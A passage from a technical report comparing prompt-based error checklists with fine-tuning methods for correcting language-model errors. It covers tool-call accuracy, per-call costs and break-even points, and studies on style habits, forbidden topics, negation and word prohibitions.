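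### The same models, prompted and trained

The next table gives the average combined score over the five sets of requests.

| Model | Untreated | Checklist in the prompt | KTO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 48.29 | 65.52 | 69.62 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.67 | 66.42 | 73.38 |
| Llama3-70B | 70.06 | 72.63 | 74.78 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 72.67 | 74.20 | 74.48 |

Training did better on average for every model. The clearest case is Llama3.1-8B, where the checklist added 1.75 points and training added 8.71. For Llama3.1-70B, the lead over the checklist was only 0.28 points. (The results table labels that trained model "Llama3-70B", but it appears in the Llama 3.1 group and has different scores from the other one.)

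The averages hide a good deal of variation. These are the combined scores of Llama3.1-8B on each set:

| Test set | Requests | Untreated | Checklist in the prompt | KTO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 399 | 63.62 | 64.61 | 80.99 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 127 | 50.25 | 51.29 | 61.02 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 114 | 50.79 | 55.94 | 56.45 |
| Seal-Tools | 294 | 86.53 | 87.94 | 86.18 |
| Nexus Raven | 318 | 72.17 | 72.35 | 82.28 |

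Nearly all of the advantage of fine-tuning over the checklist came from API-Bank and Nexus Raven. The two methods scored almost the same on Tool-Alpaca, and on Seal-Tools the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the model with neither method applied. With Llama3-8B, the checklist beat fine-tuning on both Tool-Alpaca (55.49 against 52.40) and Seal-Tools (87.27 against 81.93).

A further test used Seal-Tools requests that take several steps. The model sees the results of earlier calls in the conversation and has to write the next call. Llama3.1-8B scored 10.77 with neither method, 14.09 after training and 15.87 with the checklist. On tool names alone, it scored 47.51 with neither method, 57.14 with the checklist and 67.15 after training. The trained model was better at choosing the tool, but the prompted model did well enough on the parameters to score higher overall. Cui and colleagues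 don't state how many requests this test had, and the checklist's lead of 1.78 points is small when all the overall scores are so low.

The checklist helped the weakest model most. Llama3-8B gained 17 points on average, while GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, gained 1.26. Llama3-8B's score on Nexus Raven rose from 17.44 to 58.30. On Tool-Alpaca, formatting errors were among its most common failures before HiTEC and much rarer afterward. A model that can't produce readable output will score badly even if it chooses the right tool, so much of the early gain may come from a reminder about format.

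The two GPT models could also call tools through OpenAI's built-in interface. On Tool-Alpaca, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 72.73 with that interface and 58.79 with the checklists. GPT-4-Turbo scored about the same with either on Tool-Alpaca, and higher with the checklists on the other three sets where the comparison was possible. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model with good built-in tool calling would probably make fewer of these errors.

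### How much comes from the bad examples?

HiTEC's training data included both correct and faulty calls. SFT on the correct calls alone might have given Llama3.1-8B much of the same 8.71-point gain, but Cui and colleagues don't report that test.

The correct calls may have mattered. Training raised Llama3.1-8B's average score for tool names from 83.65 to 88.34, more than the checklist did, even though the template for faulty calls has no wrong tool names. Better formatting could explain part of this gain, since software can't find a tool name in a call it can't read. The model must have learned the rest from the correct calls or from other kinds of errors.

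The Qwen2.5 results are a harder comparison because the baseline, Hammer 2.0, is a family of Qwen2.5 models that another group had already tuned for tool calling. Cui and colleagues trained the ordinary Qwen2.5 models with HiTEC and compared the two families by average combined score.

| Parameters | Hammer 2.0 | Qwen2.5 with HiTEC training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 53.53 | 64.74 | 11.21 |
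| 1.5 billion | 68.98 | 69.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 68.44 | 68.54 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 73.10 | 73.65 | 0.55 |

HiTEC was far ahead of Hammer at the smallest size and roughly level at the others. On the multi-step test, the 7-billion-parameter Hammer model had the better combined score, 17.24 against 14.65. The two families differ in data as well as method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bad examples either. It does suggest that any decent tool training would bring most of the large gains over plain Llama.

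Cui and colleagues ran a better test of the bad examples by changing how they were made. They trained Qwen2.5 models on faulty calls based on the general list alone, then on faulty calls that also drew on the tool-specific lists. If everything else stayed the same, the difference in scores must come from the bad examples. The scores are for names and parameters on Tool-Alpaca.

| Parameters | Untreated | General list only | With tool-specific lists |
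|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.83 | 31.71 | 38.76 |
| 1.5 billion | 16.03 | 28.97 | 52.26 |
| 3 billion | 47.75 | 51.61 | 56.08 |
| 7 billion | 57.12 | 58.40 | 59.19 |

The choice of bad examples made a difference of 23 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but less than one point for the 7-billion-parameter model. On Seal-Tools, the gains were 21 and 3 points. Models, at least small ones, thus seem to learn more from specific errors than from generic ones. This fits the earlier point about squeezing, since a capable model may rarely make the invented mistakes.

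Cui and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written lists have gaps and that simulated errors may not reflect real ones. They suggest updating the lists from records of actual tool use.

### Taking one error off the list

To test whether each line in the list reduces the type of error it describes, Cui and colleagues removed the error types one at a time from the prompting version and counted the errors that remained. In the main test, on Tool-Alpaca with Llama3.1-70B, removing any of the eight types led to more errors of that type. The list apparently didn't just make the model more careful in general.

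This evidence is useful to anyone who maintains a checklist, but the counts are small. The chart's scale stops at about 15 errors per type, so a change of two or three could easily be chance. Errors outside the eight types were also slightly more common with the full list than with a shortened one. A longer checklist may draw attention to the errors on it and somewhat away from others.

Without the line about output format, software often couldn't read the calls. The lines about wrong tools and wrong numbers of tools mattered most on Tool-Alpaca, where a request may need more than one tool. Removing the lines about empty and redundant parameters hurt several models. There is no matching experiment for training, so it's unclear whether leaving one type of faulty call out of the training data would bring back only that type of error.

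### What the checklist adds to each call

Cui and colleagues measured token use and running time on Tool-Alpaca. They give token totals for the whole set, so the table shows those totals divided by the set's 114 requests. The Llama times are for runs on four Nvidia A100 processors.

| Model | Checklist | Prompt tokens per request | Cost per request | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 679 | $0.0078 | 60.75 |
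| | General | 906 | $0.0100 | 60.67 |
| | Both | 2,823 | $0.0302 | 61.95 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 713 | 0.036 s | 24.86 |
| | General | 939 | 0.045 s | 52.39 |
| | Both | 2,837 | 0.132 s | 55.49 |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 716 | 0.037 s | 50.79 |
| | General | 943 | 0.046 s | 52.33 |
| | Both | 2,909 | 0.137 s | 55.94 |

With GPT-4-Turbo, the full method nearly quadrupled the cost for a gain of 1.2 points. On 114 requests, that gain could come from one or two more correct calls. The general list alone cost 28% more than no list and brought no gain.

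For Llama3-8B, by contrast, the general list would be the obvious choice, because it takes only about 226 tokens and brought 27.5 of the 30.6 points that the full method gained. But for the next version of the model, Llama3.1-8B, the general list brought only 1.5 of the 5.2 points.

For GPT-4-Turbo, most of the increase from 906 to 2,823 tokens comes from the second round. A chat request normally resends the conversation so far, so the second prompt would contain the 906 tokens of the first, the model's answer of about 32 tokens and the tool-specific list. That leaves about 980 tokens for the list.

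### When training becomes cheaper

Training costs money once, while a checklist costs money on every call. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of training beyond the cost of writing the lists, which both versions of HiTEC need. Let $c$ be the amount that the checklist adds to each call, and $d$ the amount by which the trained model costs more per call than the untrained one without a checklist. After $N$ calls, the checklist has cost $Nc$ and training has cost $F + Nd$. The two are equal at

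$$N^* = \frac{F}{c - d}$$

and training is cheaper from then on. If $d$ is as large as $c$, training never becomes cheaper.

The computing part of $F$ can be surprisingly small. Together AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, charges by the number of training tokens times the number of passes over them, with a minimum of $4 (*Pricing*). If HiTEC's 12,000 samples average 750 tokens, about the length of a request and a call on Tool-Alpaca, one pass covers 9 million tokens. In July 2026 Spheron, a cloud computing company, listed the price of training all the weights of a small model with DPO at a competitor, Fireworks AI, as $2 per million tokens. KTO should cost about the same, so one pass would cost about $18, or $180 if there were really 120,000 samples.

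People's time costs more. At $50 an hour, the 5 to 34 hours that Mishra and colleagues estimated for preparing one task's data would cost $250 to $1,700. The calculations below assume that $F$ is $1,000, including checking the data and testing the trained model. The results scale in proportion to $F$.

For GPT-4-Turbo, the full checklist adds $0.0224 per call ($0.0302 − $0.0078). If a developer could have trained the model for $1,000 and then run it at the normal price, training would have become cheaper than using the full checklist after about 45,000 calls. It would have become cheaper than using the general list alone, which adds $0.0022 per call, after about 455,000.

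A higher price for the trained model changes this a lot. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and a fine-tuned version cost 50% more. A call like the ones on Tool-Alpaca would have cost about $0.0030 with the fine-tuned model and $0.0026 with the ordinary model and the general list, so training would never have paid for itself against that list. The full two-round method would have cost $0.0077 per call, and training would have paid for itself against it after about 214,000 calls.

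### The same sum with late-2026 prices

Prices per token have fallen since then, and prompt caching has made repeated text cheaper still. What a language model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so when two requests begin with the same text, the provider can keep the results from the first and reuse them for the second. It then charges less for that part of the prompt.

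Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices for Claude Fable 5.2. Ordinary input costs $8 per million tokens, writing text to a five-minute cache costs $10, and reading it back costs $0.20. Caching a checklist is therefore more expensive if the developer uses it only once in five minutes, but cheaper if they use it twice ($10.20 against $16 per million tokens). With a one-hour cache, where writing costs $16, caching becomes cheaper at the third use.

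Short lists may not qualify for caching. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches the beginning of a prompt only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, sets a minimum of 512 for Claude Fable 5.1. HiTEC's general list has only about 227 tokens, but fixed text before it, such as tool descriptions, also counts towards the minimum.

The position of the list matters more. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains that reuse requires an exact match from the start of the prompt. HiTEC's tool-specific list comes after the user's request, which is different every time, so the provider has to process the list again for each request. A developer who wants the discount has to put the lists first and the request last. Even then, caching may fail. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-5.6 failed to reuse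 a fixed beginning of 3,900 to 45,000 tokens when only the question after it changed. This is only one report, but it would be wise to check the bill for cached tokens.

Fireworks AI has both serving and training prices for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, so the costs of both methods can be calculated for the same model. Input costs $0.30 per million tokens, cached input $0.006 and output $1.20. Training costs $4.98 per million tokens, or about $45 for one pass over HiTEC's 12,000 samples. Computing the reference model's probabilities adds a few dollars, which leaves the total well within the assumed $1,000.

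The table uses GPT-4-Turbo's token counts from Tool-Alpaca. It assumes that the trained model costs the same per token as the ordinary one, that the tool descriptions don't change between requests, and that the fixed text is read from the cache on every request. The first row repeats the older result for comparison.

| Use of the checklist | Extra cost per 1,000 calls | Calls before training is cheaper |
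|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo | $22.40 | 45,000 |
| Two rounds, DeepSeek, no caching | $0.68 | 1.5 million |
| Two rounds, DeepSeek, with caching | $0.35 | 2.9 million |
| One round, both lists first, DeepSeek, with caching | $0.007 | 138 million |

Caching only halves the cost of the two-round method, because the tool-specific list comes too late in the conversation to benefit. If both lists come at the start, in a single round, the cost almost disappears. But that version covers only one tool. An assistant with ten tools would need about 10,000 tokens of lists, and training would become cheaper after 17 million calls. Cui and colleagues didn't test the one-round version, so it may not work as well as having the model check a finished call in a second round.

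Hosting can make training more expensive than the table suggests. Fireworks AI's price list includes shared servers as an option for fine-tuned models, but its *Cost structure* requires a dedicated deployment for models with LoRA adapters. One H100 processor costs $8 an hour, or $5,760 for a month of continuous use. Even if one processor is enough and there are no further charges per token, a developer would need about 6.2 million calls a month before the deployment cost less than running the ordinary model with the full, uncached checklist. Up to 100 adapters can share a deployment, which helps a company with many fine-tuned models. Deployments also shut down when idle, so a service with traffic for only a few hours a day would cost less to host.

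The fine-tuned model also has to stay available long enough to reach the break-even point. When OpenAI retires a base model, it retires the models fine-tuned from it too, so the developer must pay $F$ again, whereas a checklist can move to the new model after some testing. OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning anyway. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't start new training jobs either.

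The better financial argument for training is that it may let a developer use a smaller model. In HiTEC's tests, the trained Llama3.1-8B averaged 73.38, slightly more than the untreated Llama3.1-70B at 72.67. At Fireworks AI, GLM 5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, while the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash costs $0.15 and $0.50. Without caching, switching to Flash would save about $0.97 per 1,000 calls of Tool-Alpaca's length. That would repay $1,000 of training after roughly a million calls, if the trained small model matches the large one and the developer can serve it at the listed price.

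## Other direct comparisons of prompting and training

HiTEC compared prompting and training on tool calls, which are either right or wrong. Other studies have compared them on writing style, forbidden topics and general preferences. Most used the same model for both methods, but only some tested the correction on cases unlike those used to teach it.

### The "not X but Y" habit

Language models often generate a denial followed by a grander claim, as in "This is not a phone. It is a way of life." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tried to reduce this pattern in Italian texts, both by prompting and by fine-tuning.

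For the prompting test, three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote 72 speeches, argumentative essays and promotional texts. Half came from a neutral prompt, and half from the same prompt with a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid "not X but Y" phrasing. A program counted such phrases per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p-value |
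|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

Chance could easily explain the drop in promotional text. With the instruction, Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction, while Haiku used it about half as often. The instruction names both the error and the correction, so the test can't show which of them reduced the models' use of the construction.

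Boggia ran the training tests on an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic text and a plain paraphrase of it. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but training didn't reduce the construction on new prompts, where its density rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Likelihood displacement could explain the rise, since the two texts in each pair had the same content, but Boggia doesn't report the probabilities needed to check this. The rise may also be noise, because the density before training was 60.3 in this test and 75.4 in the next.

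The second attempt used SFT on 797 plain texts and cut the density from 75.4 to 1.7. The training that worked therefore used no negative examples. It also used more data and a larger adapter than the DPO attempt, so the two runs don't isolate the effect of the training method.

At 1.7, the model used the construction far less than Boggia's human reference texts, which had about 12 per 10,000 words in argument and 14 in oratory. Boggia wanted to match the human rate, and scaling the adapter offers a way to do that. With a scaling factor $\alpha$, each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \alpha BA$, where $BA$ is the part that training added. This was the density at five settings:

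| Genre | $\alpha = 0$ (off) | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 1$ (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 64.5 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Argument | 51.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Promotional | 68.5 | 96.0 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| All three | 61.4 | 55.9 | 23.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

At $\alpha = 0.75$, the construction appears in argument at the same rate as in the human reference, but it no longer appears in oratory. At a quarter strength, the adapter made promotional text worse. Each genre's figure comes from only 12 texts, so some of the differences between genres are probably due to chance.

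The human rates are also uncertain. The one for argument comes from a single author, Cesare Beccaria. When Boggia and a second annotator checked the detector's hits by hand, 82% of those in model-written text were real examples, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the same share holds for the reference texts, the true human rate for argument may be closer to 2 than to 12, and the full-strength adapter would be overcorrecting only slightly.

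Training removed the construction almost completely, and two other methods also reduced it. Generating six texts and keeping the one with the fewest instances cut the density from 59.9 to 20.9, and having a model rewrite its draft affirmatively cut it to zero. The rewrite requires a second generation for every request, much like HiTEC's second round.

The adapter achieved a 98% reduction and the instruction about 70%, but these figures don't show that the adapter is better, because Boggia tested the instruction on Claude and the adapter on a much smaller open model. That model might have responded quite differently to the same instruction. The study is also a single-author pilot, with no significance tests for the training results and only an informal check that the texts kept their meaning. The correction did carry over to new prompts, though these were in the same language and genres. Antislop,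 a project covered later, trains against overused phrases on a larger scale.

### Twenty pairs in a prompt, a thousand in training

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison because it uses one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, and takes the material for both methods from the same sets of preference pairs.

For the prompt, a model read 20 pairs and proposed rules to explain why the good answers were better. Software merged similar rules and kept those that also fit other pairs. A model then rewrote the best rules as standing instructions of 150 to 300 words. For training, Krishnan and colleagues ran DPO with a LoRA adapter on 1,000 pairs, or 900 for the smallest dataset. Another model, GLM-5.1, judged the answers to up to 100 new requests per dataset. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the first-named version won.

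| Dataset | Prompt vs untreated | DPO vs untreated | Prompt vs DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| Correct code | 71 | 67 | 82 |
| Factual humility | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Secure code | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| Psychotherapy | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| Mixed requests | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| Average | 70 | 71 | 75 |

The first two columns don't fit with the prompt's apparently clear win in the last. Versions that beat the untreated model about equally often should be roughly level with each other. On technical questions, DPO did better than the prompt against the untreated model but lost 83% of its direct comparisons with the prompt. The judge's preferences evidently don't form a consistent ranking. Krishnan and colleagues found that its three verdicts formed a cycle for 13% to 25% of requests. On test pairs with known preferences, it picked the preferred answer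 only 60% to 70% of the time.

A safer conclusion is that a short prompt drawn from 20 pairs improved the model about as much as DPO on 50 times as many pairs. The exception is the dataset of mixed requests, where DPO clearly improved on the untreated model and the prompt barely did. Using up to 50 pairs to write the prompt didn't solve this. A few rules can describe what makes code secure, but they probably can't describe what makes an answer helpful for every kind of request.

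An early test on five of the datasets, with a different judge, compared two formats for the same rules. A prompt that described in flowing prose how the model should behave beat DPO in 70% of comparisons, while a numbered list won only 47%. With other choices of pairs, numbered lists won between 41% and 58%, so format isn't the only thing that matters. Still, a developer with a disappointing checklist could try rewriting it as a paragraph before paying for training. GEPA, covered later, also has a model write the prompt.

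### Suppressing a concept

A third way to steer a model is activation steering, which changes the values a network computes as it runs. In the simplest version, a developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the hidden embeddings at one layer. Adding the vector makes a concept more prominent in the output, and subtracting it makes the concept less prominent.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), a method for training such vectors. It learns from pairs of answers with and without a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, and needs only 72 pairs per concept. To test suppression, they gave four Gemma models requests that invited the concept, and either subtracted the vector or prompted the model to avoid the concept. Scores from 0 to 2 combined the absence of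 the concept, fluency and attention to the request.

The prompt scored higher on every model, between 1.26 and 1.45, while steering vectors trained with RePS scored between 0.83 and 1.21. However, the vectors were more robust than prompts when users tried to override the suppression.

Wu and colleagues tested LoRA adapters only at adding a concept, not at suppressing one. The best adapters beat the prompt on the smallest model, scoring 0.80 against 0.70 on one set of concepts, but scored far lower than the prompt on the largest, at 0.98 against 1.55. These results don't rule out that an adapter would suppress concepts well, because suppression is a different task.

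Later results also favor prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting did better than activation steering overall. Steering could match prompting when the target was broad, but fell further behind as the target became more specific. This suggests that steering vectors are a poor fit for error checklists, which tend to be specific. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tries to address the same weakness by making steering imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations.

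### Pink elephants

A language model may keep mentioning a topic that its prompt forbids. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) names this problem after the pink elephant, because people who are told not to think of one tend to do so. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot for applicants to British universities that must not discuss American ones.

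They used models to generate 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentions the forbidden topic. A model then criticised the last reply and rewrote it to steer the user towards a permitted topic. The original and the rewrite formed a preference pair for DPO. The test conversations used pairs of topics that were absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned the forbidden topic.

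| Model | No prohibition | Prohibition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34 | 34 |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34 | 15 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

Before training, the prohibition had no effect on the 13-billion-parameter OpenHermes model and slightly increased the smaller model's mentions of the forbidden topics. After DPO, the prohibition cut mentions by half or more, and the effect carried over to topics the models had not been trained to avoid. Without a prohibition, the trained models mentioned the topics as often as they had before training. Scores on general tests changed little.

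The trained model still needed the prohibition in its prompt each time. Training taught it to obey prohibitions in general, so a developer can change the forbidden topic without retraining. Generating the data took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors, plus another 20,000 to 30,000 for prototyping. GPT-4 obeyed about as well without this training, so it may not be worthwhile for a model that already follows instructions well. Castricato and colleagues left open whether the training would work for two forbidden topics at once, or for a whole category.

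DPO worked for them but not for Boggia. They had nearly 300 times as much data, but they also used different tasks and models, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

### "Not" in 2026

Newer models still have trouble with the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer, now wrong, to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, including about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These are odd questions, and a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, so the failure rate for ordinary prohibitions could be much lower.

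The training experiment is more useful here because it tested whether the effects of training carried over to other data. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from the PopQA benchmark and tested it on new PopQA questions and five other benchmarks. They compared unlikelihood training, SFT and DPO with their own method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT).

ALiT builds its training target from the model's own reaction to the word "not":

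$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{plain}} + k\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{plain}})$$

Here $z_{\text{plain}}$ and $z_{\text{negated}}$ are the untrained model's logits for the first token of the answer, without and with the negation, and $k$ is at least 1. Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 6 and 2 for the plain question, and 4 and 3 for the negated one. The negation moves both logits in the right direction, but "Madrid" is still ahead. ALiT increases $k$ until another answer leads by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence. If the required margin is 1, $k$ is 5/3, and the target logits are about 2.7 for "Madrid" and 3.7 for "Paris". Training then moves the model towards the probabilities given by these logits.

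The paper reports how often the model changed its answer and what share of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks for a capital. The table gives the product of these two rates, which is the percentage of usable answers. The product is approximate for the other benchmarks because their figures are averages. Variety is highest when the model doesn't repeat the same answer.

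| Method | Usable answers, PopQA | Usable answers, other benchmarks | Variety, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58 | 45 | 80 |
| Unlikelihood | 54 | 52 | 84 |
| DPO | 43 | 52 | 84 |
| SFT | 97 | 86 | 39 |
| ALiT | 96 | 83 | 76 |

DPO made the model change its answer every time on PopQA, but the model gave fewer usable answers than before. Unlikelihood training had a similar result. Both methods lowered the probability of the old answer, and much of that probability evidently went to words that weren't the right kind of answer, as expected from the three-token example.

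SFT carried over well by this measure, but the model had mostly learned a few stock answers. When the forbidden answer was the one the model most often gave to negated questions, it changed its answer 34% of the time without training, 19% after SFT and 40% after ALiT. None of the methods reduced general ability much, and SFT reduced it the most, by about one point. Yoon and colleagues didn't try a clearer prompt, such as "Name a city other than the capital of Spain", which might have fixed many of these errors without training.

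### Corrections that spread too far

Some corrections should apply only in certain situations. A user who tells an assistant "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may still want them in messages to friends. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 such pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

For prompting, the prompt contained the feedback and an instruction to apply it only where relevant. For training, GPT-4 generated requests to which the feedback applied. Mistral answered each request normally, then revised its answer to follow the feedback. The original answer was the negative example and the revision was the good one. The first score below measures how much better the model followed the feedback on relevant requests, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much its behaviour changed on requests where the feedback was irrelevant,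 so lower is better.

| Method | Relevant requests | Irrelevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFT with irrelevant requests added | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Where the feedback was relevant, putting it in the prompt worked best, but this also changed many answers where the feedback was not relevant. DPO had the worst score in both columns. The second score counts changes in either direction, so ordinary variation between answers probably accounts for some of it, but the gap between 0.52 for DPO and 0.15 for C3PO is too large to dismiss.

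Stephan and colleagues propose a fix called C3PO. It runs DPO on the relevant requests and, at the same time, SFT on the model's original answers to requests where nothing should change. Half of the requests used for SFT are unrelated to the feedback, and half only resemble relevant ones. For example, if the feedback is about answers to Python coding questions, a similar but irrelevant request could be a question about C++ libraries. These similar requests work like Winston's near misses, except that the request is what differs slightly from the target. In the calendar example, a developer who trains a model to include dates could add requests that give no date, with answers in which the model asks for one.

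In a small follow-up, the team trained one adapter for each piece of feedback in ten pairs, then added the two adapters in each pair together. The combined adapters followed both pieces of feedback about as well as separate adapters did, with no more spread. A developer with a long list of errors might therefore be able to train an adapter per error and combine them, but ten pairs are weak evidence that combining dozens of adapters would work.

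*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with written critiques in their input may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

### Corrections that don't spread far enough

The opposite problem occurs when a model can use a lesson only in the form in which it learned it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through prompting and through fine-tuning, then tested what it could infer. The information was factual, so the study is only indirect evidence about negative examples. But it is one of the few that use matched data to compare how well the two methods generalize.

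In one test, the model learned facts about fictional celebrities, with the name always before the description (such as "the director of a certain film"). It then had to pick the name that matched a description. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers during training.

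The gap was smaller in other tests. On reversals with made-up words (if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp), prompting still had a noticeable advantage. It also did better on syllogisms. In a larger set of articles about an invented system of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone let the model draw some reversed conclusions, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusions. When the model was given only the wider category something belonged to, neither method helped much.

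Lampinen and colleagues then combined prompting and fine-tuning. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data matched or beat prompting in many of the tests. The fine-tuned model no longer had to make the inference when it answered, because the added data already contained it.

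The same approach might work for error lists. A model prompted with "Do not leave out required parameters" could write examples of the error for email, payment and travel tools, and a developer could train on those as well as on calendar calls. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model and did not test error corrections, so it is unknown whether this would close the gap for negative examples.

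## Experiments with errors and prohibitions in the prompt

A warning in a prompt can prevent an error, but it also adds a mention of the error to the text that the model continues. In the experiments below, prohibitions usually made the forbidden output less common, though they often failed when the model was otherwise very likely to produce it. Bad examples had mixed results, and unlabelled mistakes earlier in a conversation were clearly harmful.

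### Forbidding the obvious word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, can avoid a word it would normally use. Each of 2,500 prompts had a gap with one obvious answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) or "The capital of France is ___" (Paris). There were 500 prompts of each type: idioms, facts, common-sense statements, descriptive sentences and surreal sentences. The model had to answer in one English word and was told not to use the obvious one, for example "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition, or 40,000 in all.

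Rana measures how strongly the model favours a word by its semantic pressure, $P_0$, which is the probability that the answer starts with that word when nothing forbids it. $P_0$ includes the probabilities of variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but excludes longer words such as "Parisian".

| $P_0$ | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
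| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

Rana fitted the curve $p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$ to these answers, where $p$ is the chance of a violation and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in DPO. The curve gives a 5% chance of a violation for a word the model would never use and 45% for one it would always use. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so it predicts averages much better than single cases. Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first version of the paper, so figures quoted from that version no longer hold.

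The prohibition failed 44% of the time, but without it the model would have used these words at least 80% of the time. Rana gives the average change in probability separately for prompts where the prohibition worked and prompts where it failed. If we weight the two averages by the number of prompts, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points when $P_0$ was at least 0.8. When $P_0$ was below 0.2, it raised the probability slightly, by about one point at most. The prohibition was therefore most useful where the error was likely.

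The task is also harder than most uses of a checklist, because the prohibited word, "Paris", is the right answer and a one-word reply leaves no good alternative. A calendar assistant that avoids a tool call without a date can write the correct call instead.

### Where the prohibition takes effect

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, which update the hidden embedding one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. The logit lens applies the matrix $W$ to the embedding after a given layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.

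Rana found that the forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21, with or without the prohibition, and gained it in layers 22 to 27. For words with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the prohibition reduced the final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 where it worked, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 where it failed. In the last layer, attention lowered the word's logit by 1.2 in the successes and 0.8 in the failures. The feed-forward part raised it by 9.7 in the successes and 12.4 in the failures, so it accounts for more of the difference than attention does.

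The model attended more to the forbidden word ("Paris") than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this imbalance can't explain the failures.

Naming the word in a prohibition made it more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In another 40% of the failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to keep the word out, and in the remaining 33% it had little effect. In most failures, therefore, the prohibition suppressed the word too weakly rather than making it more likely.

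To test for cause and effect, Rana ran the model with the prohibition and replaced the embedding at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the embedding from a run without it. Replacements up to layer 17 changed nothing, because later layers could still read the prohibition elsewhere in the prompt. At layer 26, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 in the successes. In the failures, replacements from layer 20 onwards lowered it, by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had left more of the word in the embedding than there would have been without it. (Rana also reports a rise of 0.38 at layer 27, but a replacement in the last layer restores the original prediction by construction.)

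Rana suggests banning a category ("Do not mention any cities") or describing what to write instead, but did not test either.

### Playing Taboo

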